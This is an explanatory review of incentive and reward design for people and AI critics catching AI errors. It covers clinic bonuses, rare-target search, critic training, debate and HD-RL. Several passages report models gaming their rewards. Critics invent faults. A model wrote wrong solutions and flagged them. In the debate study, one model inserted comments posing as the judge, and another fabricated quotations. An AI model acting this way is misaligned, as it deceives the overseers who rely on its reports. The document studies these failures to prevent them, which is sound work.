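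Suppose the clinic pays a doctor a bonus for every correct answer she enters as her own. If the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 moles, she could copy all its recommendations and collect 950 bonuses without catching any of its mistakes. She would earn nothing this way if the clinic instead paid only for correct overrides.

The override bonus has to be much larger than the bonus for independent work, because she earns it only when the AI is wrong and she is right. If both are right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, this happens in 16% of cases. To make an effort of 0.1 worthwhile, the bonus must then be 0.1/0.16 = 0.625, five times the bonus for independent work. If both are right 95% of the time, it must be about 2.1, more than twice the reward for a correct decision. A large bonus also lowers the override threshold, from 50% to about 33% when γ and β are both 1, so she would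 override some advice that she thought was probably right.

### Raising the stakes for every decision

A simpler approach is to pay more for every correct decision. In Holstein and colleagues' model, a larger γ shrinks the bias λ/(γ + β), because the same effort is smaller relative to the stakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 114 people who had to find which of four exits led out of a large maze. An AI suggested an exit, and half the participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. Everyone earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

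People accepted fewer wrong suggestions at 50 cents than at 1 cent. The reported coefficient of 0.93 appears to be in log-odds, which would mean that the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about two and a half times as high at 1 cent. Showing the AI's route had a much larger effect than raising the pay. Its coefficient was 2.47, which would mean that the odds were about twelve times as high when the route wasn't shown. Participants who saw the route could check it by eye, because the AI's wrong routes went through a wall.

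Each person saw only four wrong suggestions, split between the two pay rates. The study measured overreliance but did not report whether the higher pay also made people reject right suggestions. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that solving mazes is low-stakes and may not resemble medicine or criminal justice.

*Raising the Stakes* (2025) is less encouraging. People with more at stake took longer to decide, yet they gave up right answers for wrong advice more often (a lower RSR), though this second difference was only a trend. In general, people who took longer were better at keeping their right answers, but this pattern was weaker when the stakes were high.

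In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles in which the obvious answer is often wrong, and let them consult an AI they had secretly made accurate or faulty. In their first experiment, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was accurate and lowered it by 15 when it was faulty. Their third experiment added feedback and paid people for each correct answer. People did better overall, but the faulty AI still reduced their accuracy.

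*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a similar result. Higher stakes raised accuracy by 5.8 points among people without AI advice and by 7.4 points among people with it. The 1.6-point difference could easily be chance, so higher stakes did not clearly change how much the advice helped.

One possible reason for the mixed results is that effort helps more in some tasks than in others. People can check a route through a maze by tracing it, but when they cannot verify an answer however hard they think, they may respond to higher stakes by trusting whichever source seems more reliable. Researchers have not tested this directly. The studies are also hard to compare because their pay schemes differ, and *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of how researchers pay participants in such studies, notes that few studies discuss how incentives might have affected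 their results.

### People miss more targets when targets are rare

An accurate AI rarely makes mistakes, and people are bad at finding rare things. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe two causes. People stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. In signal detection terms, sensitivity usually stays the same and the criterion moves. Researchers have found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as students.

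People rewarded only for accuracy should make part of this shift, because a doubtful shape in a suitcase is less likely to be a weapon when weapons are rare. In these experiments people look for targets in images, not errors in an AI's advice, but a doctor who expects one in 20 of an AI's recommendations to be bad faces a similar task.

Asking more people does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. Voting makes the usual answer more likely, even when that answer is wrong. If each person independently has a 40% chance of catching a target, a majority of three catches it only 35% of the time.

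### A field experiment on feedback

Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two thirds of the images were unlabelled, and 20% of these showed cancerous cells. The other third had known answers. Users got feedback on these, and their scores on them determined the prizes. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the known images for some users and in 50% for others.

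For users who answered yes or no, this in effect compares a plain accuracy reward with a balanced one. Prizes depended on the share of known images that a user labelled correctly, so finding cancerous cells counted for much more when they made up half of those images. The experiment also changed the feedback, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the prizes.

With the 20% mix, users missed 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled work and raised false alarms on 10 to 15% of the healthy ones. With the 50% mix, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The share of cancerous cells in the unlabelled work was the same throughout.

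The best labels came from a different remedy. Epping and colleagues asked some users for the probability that a cell was cancerous and averaged nine such answers for each image. Before averaging, they recalibrated each user's answers against the known images. The averages were still much too low: among images with an average between about 29% and 43%, roughly three quarters were cancerous. The researchers corrected the averages with a formula fitted to the known images,

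new log-odds = *k* × old log-odds + *m*,

where *m* moves every probability up or down and *k* spreads them out or draws them together. With *k* = 1 and *m* = 1, for example, 35% becomes 59%. After the correction, labels from the group with the 20% mix missed only about 9% of cancerous cells, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy ones. An image classifier trained on these labels also missed fewer cancerous cells than classifiers trained on the other labels from that group.

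This supports collecting probabilities at the natural error rate and correcting them afterwards, instead of balancing the cases that people learn from. But this approach required several people per case and a supply of cases with known answers. Recalibrating each user separately raised individuals' miss rate to nearly 60%.

### Changing payoffs and adding known targets

Rewards can reduce the prevalence effect without adding cases. Kunar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Vidhya Navalpakkam and colleagues in which people missed fewer rare targets when they earned money for correct answers and lost it for misses. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that paying more for some targets than others helped people find rare ones faster and more accurately, but frequency had the stronger effect when reward and frequency favored different targets.

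Feedback alone can have a similar effect to money. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training look for tumours in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. Some participants were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer tumours but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell mammograms with tumours from those without did not change significantly. Another group, given false feedback about both kinds of error, raised more false alarms without missing fewer tumours. An error-weighted payment could easily have the same result, making people more suspicious but no better at recognising mistakes.

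Airports use another method, called Threat Image Projection, in which software adds a fake weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and immediately tells screeners if they find it. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain. Detection was higher in airports that had adopted the system than in others, but the performance data are classified, so outside researchers cannot easily check why.

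*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the principle in the laboratory. Students searched for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, with feedback, raised the share of displays containing one to 25%. Students then found more of the Ts in the original displays, with no increase in false alarms. But false alarms were so rare in this easy task that the experiment could hardly have revealed a change in how readily students reported a T. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier tests of seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

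The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that this happened because students looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, but did not inspect more shapes overall. In a clinic, planting obviously wrong diagnoses might make doctors better at catching obvious errors but no better at catching the AI's subtler mistakes.

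To raise the error rate from 5% to 20%, the clinic would also have to add nearly 190 planted errors to every 1,000 real recommendations. Seeing more errors might lead doctors to value the AI less. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. The clinic could limit this loss of confidence by telling doctors about each planted error as soon as they had decided the case.

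## Training critics to find errors when one verdict is more common

A critic is a model that judges other models' answers. It reads a question and an answer, looks for faults, and usually ends with a verdict of "right" or "wrong". If most of the answers are right, or most are wrong, the critic can earn most of its reward by always giving the more common verdict.

A developer who knows the correct answers can score these verdicts without waiting for a person to decide. The reward still follows the formula for team accuracy, but *p* is now the share of answers that are right, *a* is the share of right answers that the critic approves, and *d* is the share of wrong answers that it flags.

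In mathematics, the more common verdict during training is often "wrong", because models fail most of their attempts at hard problems. A critic can then be right most of the time by rejecting every solution without checking it.

### Rejecting every answer

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained critics to judge solutions to mathematics problems. They gave a small language model the correct solution to each problem and had it write example critiques, discarded those that reached the wrong verdict, and trained the critic to imitate the rest. They then used reinforcement learning to reward each correct verdict. In one training set about 75% of the solutions were wrong, and the critic soon began to call nearly all of them wrong. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

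If 75% of the solutions in a set are wrong, a critic that always answers "wrong" is correct 75% of the time. A critic that correctly judges 70% of the right solutions and 70% of the wrong ones is correct only 70% of the time. Training won't necessarily teach the critic to reject everything, because it scores highest by approving any solution that is more likely right than wrong. Rejecting everything scores highest only while the critic can seldom identify such solutions, which is likely early in training.

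Rewarding caught errors more heavily would make the collapse worse, because rejecting everything would earn even more reward. The extra weight has to go to the rarer label, which here is "right".

The evidence for the collapse is a record of the critic's verdicts during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues don't compare the final accuracy of critics trained on the two mixes, but they do show that the balanced critic was useful. A small model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a majority vote among its answers was right 55.7% of the time. Weighting the votes by the critic's verdicts raised this to 58.2%. For a larger model, the figure rose from 61.8% to 63.0%.

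### Balancing the cases or weighting the rare ones

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, compared two remedies. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. The model wrote five solutions to each problem and then several critiques of some of those solutions. These critiques are the "second-order rollout" of the title. The model received a reward of 0.7 for each correct verdict.

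About 10% of the solutions were right early in training and about 45% later. To work out the effect on the critic, the paper assumes that over a short stretch of training any gain in *d* costs an equal loss in *a*. Shifting one percentage point from *a* to *d* then changes the average reward by

0.7 × (1 − 2*p*) points,

which is 0.56 when 10% of solutions are right and 0.07 when 45% are. The pressure to call solutions wrong is therefore much stronger at the start.

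Their filter discards every problem on which all five solutions are right or all five are wrong. From each remaining problem it keeps one right and one wrong solution, picked at random. The alternative keeps a random sample of solutions and changes the payments:

- 0.35/*p* for approving a right solution
- 0.35/(1 − *p*) for flagging a wrong one

At *p* = 0.1 these are 3.5 and 0.39. The average reward is then 0.35 × (*a* + *d*), which is proportional to the balanced reward.

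| Training data | Accuracy of verdicts | Accuracy of the model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Random solutions, equal payments | 74.9% | 57.3% |
| Random solutions, rare label weighted | 77.4% | 58.0% |
| Filtered, one right and one wrong | 78.6% | 59.3% |

The verdict test used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so a critic that always gave the same verdict would have scored 50%. The critic trained on the natural mix didn't collapse into giving only one verdict here, but its verdicts were 3.7 points less accurate than those of the critic trained with the filter. Weighting recovered about two thirds of that difference.

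The figures are averages over five sets of problems for a single 7-billion-parameter model, so the 1.2-point gap between the filter and the weights could be chance. If the gap is real, balance may not fully explain it. The filter gives the critic a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, so the critic gains nothing by guessing from how hard the problem looks. With weights alone, the critic can still earn reward by guessing that solutions to hard-looking problems are wrong. Large weights also let a few rare cases dominate each update, which makes learning less steady.

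### How a weight can cancel out

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one widely used training method that can cancel weights by rescaling. For each case, GRPO samples a group of outputs and calculates how far each output's reward is above or below the group's average. It then divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes any constant that multiplies all the rewards for a case.

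Suppose a critic gives four verdicts on one wrong recommendation and only one verdict is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The developer wants this case to count ten times as much.

| Verdict | Reward | GRPO score | Reward × 10 | GRPO score | Score if the weight comes after the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" (correct) | 1 | +1.73 | 10 | +1.73 | +17.3 |
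| "Right" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | −5.8 |
| "Right" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | −5.8 |
| "Right" | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.58 | −5.8 |

Multiplying the rewards by ten also multiplies their standard deviation by ten, so the scores stay the same. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the general formula for rewards of 0 and 1, in which the scores depend only on *g*, the share of the group that is correct: each correct output scores √((1 − *g*)/*g*) and each incorrect one scores −√(*g*/(1 − *g*)).

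Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, describe this cancellation and how to avoid it. They weighted mathematics and programming problems by difficulty rather than training critics, but the algebra is the same. One fix is to apply the weight after the division, as in the last column, which makes the case's contribution to the training loss ten times as large. The other is to leave out the division, which gives weighted scores of +7.5 and −2.5, compared with +0.75 and −0.25 without the weight.

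Leaving out the division should do little harm when rewards are simply right or wrong. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that the division made little difference on mathematics problems with such rewards. The division also gives more weight to cases where nearly all the outputs earn the same reward. Without it, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), training optimises for raw accuracy and weights all cases equally, and a developer can then add weights deliberately.

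Choosing which cases to train on avoids the problem, because GRPO standardises rewards within each case and can't change how many cases of each kind there are. This is a practical reason to prefer one-to-one sampling, which Yang, Guo and colleagues used. They also left out the division by the standard deviation.

Yang, Wang and colleagues used GRPO with weighted rewards and don't discuss cancellation. However, they standardised the rewards for solutions and critiques together, so rewards with different weights shared one average and one standard deviation, and the weights need not have cancelled. Another of their experiments suggests that they didn't. When the reward was 0.8 for flagging a wrong solution and 0.6 for approving a right one, the critic approved fewer of the right solutions, but the solutions it approved were more likely to be right. Swapping the rewards had the opposite effect.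 Both results fit the threshold rule, under which the critic should call a solution wrong if the chance of error is above 43% in the first scheme or 57% in the second.

None of these fixes works on a critic that has already collapsed into giving a single verdict. If it answers "wrong" every time, all its verdicts on a given case earn the same reward, so every score is zero, and multiplying the scores by ten leaves them at zero. The developer has to balance the training before the critic collapses.

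### Planted bugs

OpenAI relied on planted errors to train CriticGPT to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Many of ChatGPT's answers had no serious bug, which made them less useful for training. The contractors who rated critiques could also struggle to tell whether an obscure complaint was true or whether the critic had missed something important.

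The contractors therefore edited the code to add subtle bugs and described each one as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to run an existing critic on the edited code and check that the critic missed the bug at least once in three tries. OpenAI didn't enforce this strictly, but the check made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

Each contractor then compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rated whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, missed anything serious, or included an invented problem or a trivial complaint, and how good it was overall. A second model learned to predict the overall ratings, and its predictions became CriticGPT's reward. Catching the planted bug therefore affected the reward only through the overall rating. Contractors also had instructions to favour accurate and concise critiques.

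Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But this second test included only bugs that a contractor had already noticed. These were easier to spot and less severe than the planted ones, so the result is weak evidence about natural bugs that people miss.

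Planting bugs also influenced what CriticGPT looked for. The model did relatively better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Planted Ts had narrowed the students' searches in a similar way.

In automated tests, critics trained only on unedited code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the ratings were less reliable, because contractors agreed less about critiques when they had no known bug to refer to. If so, planting bugs helped by giving raters something to check critiques against, and the higher number of bugs may have mattered less.

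### Catching more bugs and inventing more

A critic that makes more complaints is more likely to mention a real bug and more likely to invent one. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT write 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of passages criticised.

With a larger bonus, the search selected longer critiques, which caught more bugs but also contained more false or trivial complaints. Without the search, CriticGPT was more cautious and could be less thorough than ChatGPT. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for people using the critiques.

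Rewarding only the final verdict doesn't discourage critics from inventing faults, because a critic earns full reward for rejecting a wrong answer even if the fault it describes doesn't exist. When people checked 30 example critiques from *Critique to Verify* that all had the correct verdict, they found the analysis sound in only about four out of five.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to score a mathematical proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and list its faults. At first, the critic's reward depended on the format of its report and how close its score was to an expert's. The researchers then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score supported by an invented fault can earn nothing. Because this multiplier differs between critiques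 of the same proof, GRPO doesn't cancel it.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. But the meta-verifier rated the quality, and the critic had been trained to get high ratings from it. New expert ratings would be better evidence.

This kind of check can also make a critic more reluctant to report faults. A critic that can name the real fault in only half of flawed proofs would be rewarded for only half of its correct rejections, so it has to be more confident before rejecting a proof. To have errors caught as readily as before, a developer would have to double the reward for naming a real fault.

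Yang, Wang and colleagues checked critiques differently, by having the model revise its solution using the critique and giving the critique extra reward if the revised solution was right. A vague or invented fault should seldom help with a revision. With one revision per critique, both verdicts and solutions improved. But wrongly rejecting a right solution still earns 0.7 if the revision leaves it right, while approving it earns at most 0.8. The check therefore hardly penalises a false alarm unless it leads the model to spoil the solution.

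### Critics that judge their own answers

A model that learns to criticise its own answers can change how many of them are wrong. Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model only on its critiques, but had it judge solutions it had just written. It came to write wrong solutions and label them all as wrong. They describe this as deliberate, but the solutions earned no reward, so the model may instead have started doing this because training on critiques damaged its ability to solve problems. The problem was less severe with a fixed set of solutions, and training the model to solve problems at the same time avoided it.

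Shao and colleagues set their rewards to discourage a model from deliberately writing a bad proof and admitting that it is bad. Their model earns up to 0.76 for a proof and up to 0.24 for its assessment of that proof. A hopeless proof earns 0.24 if the model assesses it honestly and nothing if the model claims it is correct. A fully correct proof earns at least 0.76, so the model always does better to write one if it can.

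### Reaching the right verdict and convincing a judge

A critic can recognise a wrong answer and still fail to persuade anyone else. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind as part of a larger study of debate. They trained a critic on fixed solutions to mathematics problems in two ways, using the true answers to set the reward. One version rewarded the critic when its own verdict was correct. The other rewarded it when a weaker model acting as judge read its critique and reached the correct verdict.

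The critic learned to give correct verdicts reasonably well but learned to convince the judge only slowly. The two rewards are on different scales, so the curves aren't directly comparable, but the critic's verdicts show that it could tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too reluctant to change its verdict, but they didn't test either explanation. Reluctance would slow learning, because if the judge gives the same verdict whatever the critique says, all critiques earn the same reward. The paper also doesn't report the judge's results separately for right and wrong solutions, so the critic may have struggled more with one kind.

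In the main experiment, the models were trained without the true answers. One model, Alice, wrote a solution. Another, Bob, criticised it, and the weaker judge voted eight times on whether the solution was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. When trained without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own, and its accuracy fell after an early peak, whereas it held up when Bob was included. Alice's peak accuracy was 74.7% with Bob and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

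Bob always got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was right. He was told to confirm correct solutions and often did early in training, but rarely did by the end. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, he made up quotations from Alice's work. In early trials without a word limit, he won on nearly every problem by writing long critiques, which the judge was biased towards. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Letting Alice reply also helped the weakened judge stay accurate.

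Kenton and colleagues tracked a judge's Matthews correlation coefficient to detect whether the judge was merely becoming more lenient or more severe. The coefficient measures how closely verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth, however common one label is, but other scores depend partly on the mix of right and wrong answers. A judge that correctly assesses 85% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones scores 0.70 when the two are equally common, but only 0.39 when 95% of the answers are right.

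### What changes when a person reads the critique

The mix of cases matters as much for a person as for a model. Suppose the first clinic used a critic that correctly judged 78.6% of right recommendations and 78.6% of wrong ones, matching the filtered critic's average score. Among 1,000 moles, it would flag about 39 of the AI's 50 mistakes and about 203 correct recommendations, so only 16% of its warnings would be justified. One-to-one sampling can produce a capable critic, but the clinic would still have to adjust the critic's threshold before showing its warnings to doctors.

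People can remove some of the faults a critic invents. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false or trivial complaints. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own.

Better critiques don't always lead to better decisions. McAleese and colleagues also gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem worked, without running the code. Critiques from an early model made no significant difference, apparently because the critic couldn't find the bugs either. In the debate study, by contrast, the critic could often tell which solutions were wrong but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

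A frozen model judge is also a poor substitute for a doctor. It can't learn from experience that most of a critic's warnings are false, and a doctor may not share its bias toward long critiques. But it can read thousands of draft critiques and vote eight times on each, which no clinic could ask of its doctors. If a critic learns slowly even from a judge that is always available, it would take far longer to learn directly from doctors.

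## Training explanations and advice on the decisions people make

Training explanations on predicted human decisions can help people with the cases they usually get wrong. The best evidence is Shu and colleagues' AI-text experiment with their method, HD-RL. But the readers saw no recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether extra reward for cases where the AI is wrong would help people catch its mistakes.

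### How HD-RL works

HD-RL scores draft explanations with a simulator trained on people's decisions. The training and test had four steps:

1. Volunteers made 21,263 decisions about 2,712 short social media posts. People had written half of the posts before ChatGPT came out, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other half from summaries of human posts. Each post came with a few hints from one of three leading language models.
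2. Five small neural networks, which together form the simulator, learned from these decisions.
3. Another model, Qwen 3.6, wrote hints for a new batch of posts, and the simulator's predicted chance of a correct decision set its reward.
4. A further 1,277 people judged 678 new posts. They saw HD-RL's hints, one of five other kinds of hints, or none.

Each hint starts with "Look for" and doesn't say whether a person or an AI wrote the post, but its wording can still suggest an answer. In one AI-written post, the supposed author was "pumped but pretty nervous" about a new job. A hint could describe that phrase as "neatly balanced emotional contrasts", which suggests an AI wrote it, or as "informal emotive language", which suggests a person did.

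Given two sets of hints for a post it had not seen, the simulator picked the more helpful set 64.1% of the time, or 72.4% when readers' accuracy with the two sets differed by at least 25 points.

### Results for each kind of post

With the original hints, readers were right 51.3% of the time. They recognised 61.2% of human-written posts but only 41.2% of AI-written ones. The table shows accuracy in the final test, adjusted for differences between readers and between posts.

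| Hints | Human-written posts | AI-written posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 45.4% | 50.2% |
| Untrained model | 59.9% | 42.4% | 51.2% |
| Untrained model, shown good and bad examples | 63.3% | 42.6% | 53.1% |
| Trained on which hints people prefer | 62.9% | 44.9% | 54.0% |
| Trained on the model's own verdicts | 61.1% | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Trained on a language model's decisions | 61.9% | 48.3% | 55.2% |
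| HD-RL | 66.7% | 60.8% | 63.8% |

Every kind of hint helped readers with human-written posts, but only HD-RL hints clearly helped with AI-written ones. Since HD-RL raised accuracy on both, the improvement did not come simply from readers answering "AI" more often.

The best alternative followed the same steps as HD-RL but replaced the volunteers with a language model. With the original hints, that model was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than people were, so it was a poor guide to which hints people need.

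The website did not offer all seven versions at the same time, so some of the differences between them may reflect who was visiting. But the method also worked on a second task, in which people read a speech from the US Congress and decided whether the speaker was a Democrat or a Republican. Their accuracy was 61.7% with HD-RL, 51.2% with hints from an untrained model and 50.7% with no hints.

### Better hints, but perhaps not better judgment

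The gain on AI-written posts seems to have come from more accurate hints, not from readers getting better at spotting wrong ones. Shu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify the hints by the kind of author they suggested. On AI-written posts, 81.4% of HD-RL's hints pointed to an AI, compared with less than 40% for every other method.

In the original data, readers of AI-written posts were right 65.3% of the time when the hints pointed to an AI and 37.3% when they pointed to a person. In other words, they followed right hints 65.3% of the time and wrong hints 62.7% of the time. If the same rates held in the final test, accuracy with HD-RL's hints would be

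0.814 × 65.3% + 0.186 × 37.3% = 60.1%,

which is very close to the actual 60.8%. Readers may have been as easy to mislead as before, with hints that misled them less often. The calculation is rough, because the two rates come from different hints and posts. But when people chose between a set of hints that correctly suggested an AI author and one that wrongly suggested a person, they preferred the correct set only 50.8% of the time.

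HD-RL also passed on only some of the model's knowledge to readers. A version of Qwen 3.6 trained to give its own verdict was right on 85.6% of test posts, so a reader who copied those verdicts would have beaten HD-RL's readers by more than 20 points. The results don't show whether HD-RL helped readers when the model was wrong, because they are split by who wrote the post and not by whether the model would have judged it correctly.

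### Balanced labels are not balanced advice

Half of the training posts were human-written and half AI-written, so a plain accuracy reward gave the two classes equal total weight. The results show that such a reward can improve accuracy on the class that people neglect. Three other methods trained on the same posts left accuracy on AI-written posts below 50%, so balance alone was not enough. No version was trained on an unbalanced mix, so the experiment can't show how much balance contributed.

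Balancing the diagnoses in a training set is different from balancing the reward between cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. The skin clinic could train on 500 melanomas and 500 harmless moles with an AI that is right on 95% of each. Agreeing with the AI would still be correct in 950 of the 1,000 cases, so accepting its correct answers would still count 19 times as much in total as detecting its errors.

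The clinic would also have to worry about errors in the simulator. It predicted that readers would be right 71.2% of the time with HD-RL's hints, but they were right 63.7% of the time before adjustment. For the three other trained methods, its predictions were accurate or too low. This suggests that HD-RL's training partly exploited the simulator's mistakes, as one would expect when a model trains against an imperfect score. Heavy weights on AI-wrong cases could make this worse, because a simulator has the least data on those cases.

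### Does the logarithm add a weighting?

HD-RL's reward is the logarithm of *q*, the predicted chance of a correct decision. The slope of log *q* is 1/*q*, which is 5 at *q* = 0.2 and 1.25 at *q* = 0.8. A small increase in *q* therefore raises the reward four times as much at 0.2, where people usually decide wrongly, as at 0.8, where they usually decide correctly.

In the first clinic, this reward would act as a mild error weighting. The conscientious doctor is right on 96% of cases where the AI is right and 40% of cases where it is wrong. At those rates, an extra percentage point of acceptance would count about 8 times as much as an extra point of detection, instead of 19 times.

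The logarithm also discourages total persuasion. Suppose an explanation can only make the doctor more or less willing to follow all advice, right or wrong. The plain reward is highest when she follows all of it, while the average of log *q* is highest when she follows 95%, the same as the AI's accuracy. This protection is weak, because she would then catch only 5% of the AI's mistakes, and it would lower her overall accuracy from 95% to 90.5%.

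Most of this weighting probably disappeared in HD-RL, because Shu and colleagues trained with GRPO, which in its standard form rescales the rewards for each case and so cancels the weights. Suppose two sets of hints for one post have *q* values of 0.19 and 0.21, and two sets for another post have 0.79 and 0.81. The log rewards differ by 0.100 in the first pair and 0.025 in the second, but after rescaling, the rewards in both pairs are −1 and +1.

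The logarithm still has some effect when the hints for one post differ widely. With *q* values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the worst hints score −1.58 with the logarithm and −1.34 without it, while the best score 1.06 with it and 1.34 without it. Training with the logarithm therefore discourages the most misleading hints more strongly and encourages the most helpful ones less. This may be useful, but it doesn't make difficult posts count for more than easy ones. The paper leaves a comparison with the untransformed *q* to future work.

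### Training the advice for the team

In 2021, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues trained an AI's predictions, rather than its explanations, to improve the human-AI team's results (*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*). They assumed a rational user who sees the AI's answer and confidence, and accepts advice by the same rule that Holstein and colleagues later used.

Take a user who is always right alone, earns 1 for a correct decision, loses 1 for a wrong one, and spends effort worth 0.5 on working a case out. She accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is at least 75%. The expected payoff on those cases is

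2 × (probability the AI gives to the true answer) − 1,

and on all other cases it is 0.5, whatever the AI predicts. The AI therefore gains by being right where she will accept its answer, and gains nothing by improving on cases she will work out herself.

The results were mixed. On data about hospital deaths, the expected payoff of a simple model rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.7%. But the payoff based on whether its answers were correct fell from 0.800 to 0.765. On a credit dataset, the model had low confidence in every case after training, which left every decision to the user.

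No people took part, and the results are split by whether the user would accept the answer, not by whether the AI was right. The assumed user never catches a mistake that the AI makes with high confidence. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, a 2026 paper on training AI for teams, models reliance more realistically: an unsure person follows the AI with a probability that depends on trust.

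Bansal and colleagues also considered giving some cases more weight. They left this for later because the right weights would depend on the model's predictions, which change during training, and because early trials tended to oscillate. An error-weighted reward could have the same problem if the advice is still changing.

### Learning when to help

Buçinca and colleagues trained a system to choose what kind of help to show, without changing the advice itself. The system learned from the decisions of 142 people, who picked the better of two exercise plans for a fictional person. Later experiments with 316 and 964 people used the same task, with an AI that was right on 71.4% and 73.3% of questions, respectively.

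People who enjoy hard thinking were right 75% of the time with the trained system in both experiments, compared with 67% and 69% when they always saw a recommendation and an explanation. Other participants were right 70% and 77% of the time with the trained system, compared with 65% and 67% when they always saw both. These figures come from a revised manuscript, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024).

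Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes the system as taking into account how confident the AI is. In the experiments, this "confidence" was simply whether the AI was right, which is information no clinic could give the system. When the AI was wrong, the system usually withheld its help, or offered it only on request to people who seldom asked. It therefore kept people from seeing mistakes rather than helping them catch the ones they saw. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic.

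Error weighting would have made no difference here. The system kept separate scores for questions the AI got right and questions it got wrong, and multiplying every score in one group by ten doesn't change which type of help scores highest in that group. Weights matter when a model can't fully distinguish the two groups and has to compromise between them.

The study reports overreliance for each kind of help, but not for the trained system as a whole. In the first experiment, when people had help from an AI that was wrong, they chose the wrong plan 63% of the time with a recommendation and an explanation, 58% with help on request, and 72% with an explanation alone. Leaving out the verdict, as HD-RL does, therefore does not necessarily prevent overreliance, although quotations and search results without a verdict did not cause overreliance in the fact-checking study.

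### The missing experiment

No study posted on the preprint server arXiv since September 2025 appears to train explanations on human decisions and weight the reward by whether the advice was wrong. An older study, or one published elsewhere, may do both.

A partial check would take little work, because Shu and colleagues have released the readers' decisions and the trained model. A researcher could collect the model's verdict on each of the 678 test posts, then compare readers' accuracy on the posts where the verdict is right with their accuracy where it is wrong. If the model were as accurate as the version trained to give verdicts, it would be wrong on about 98 posts.

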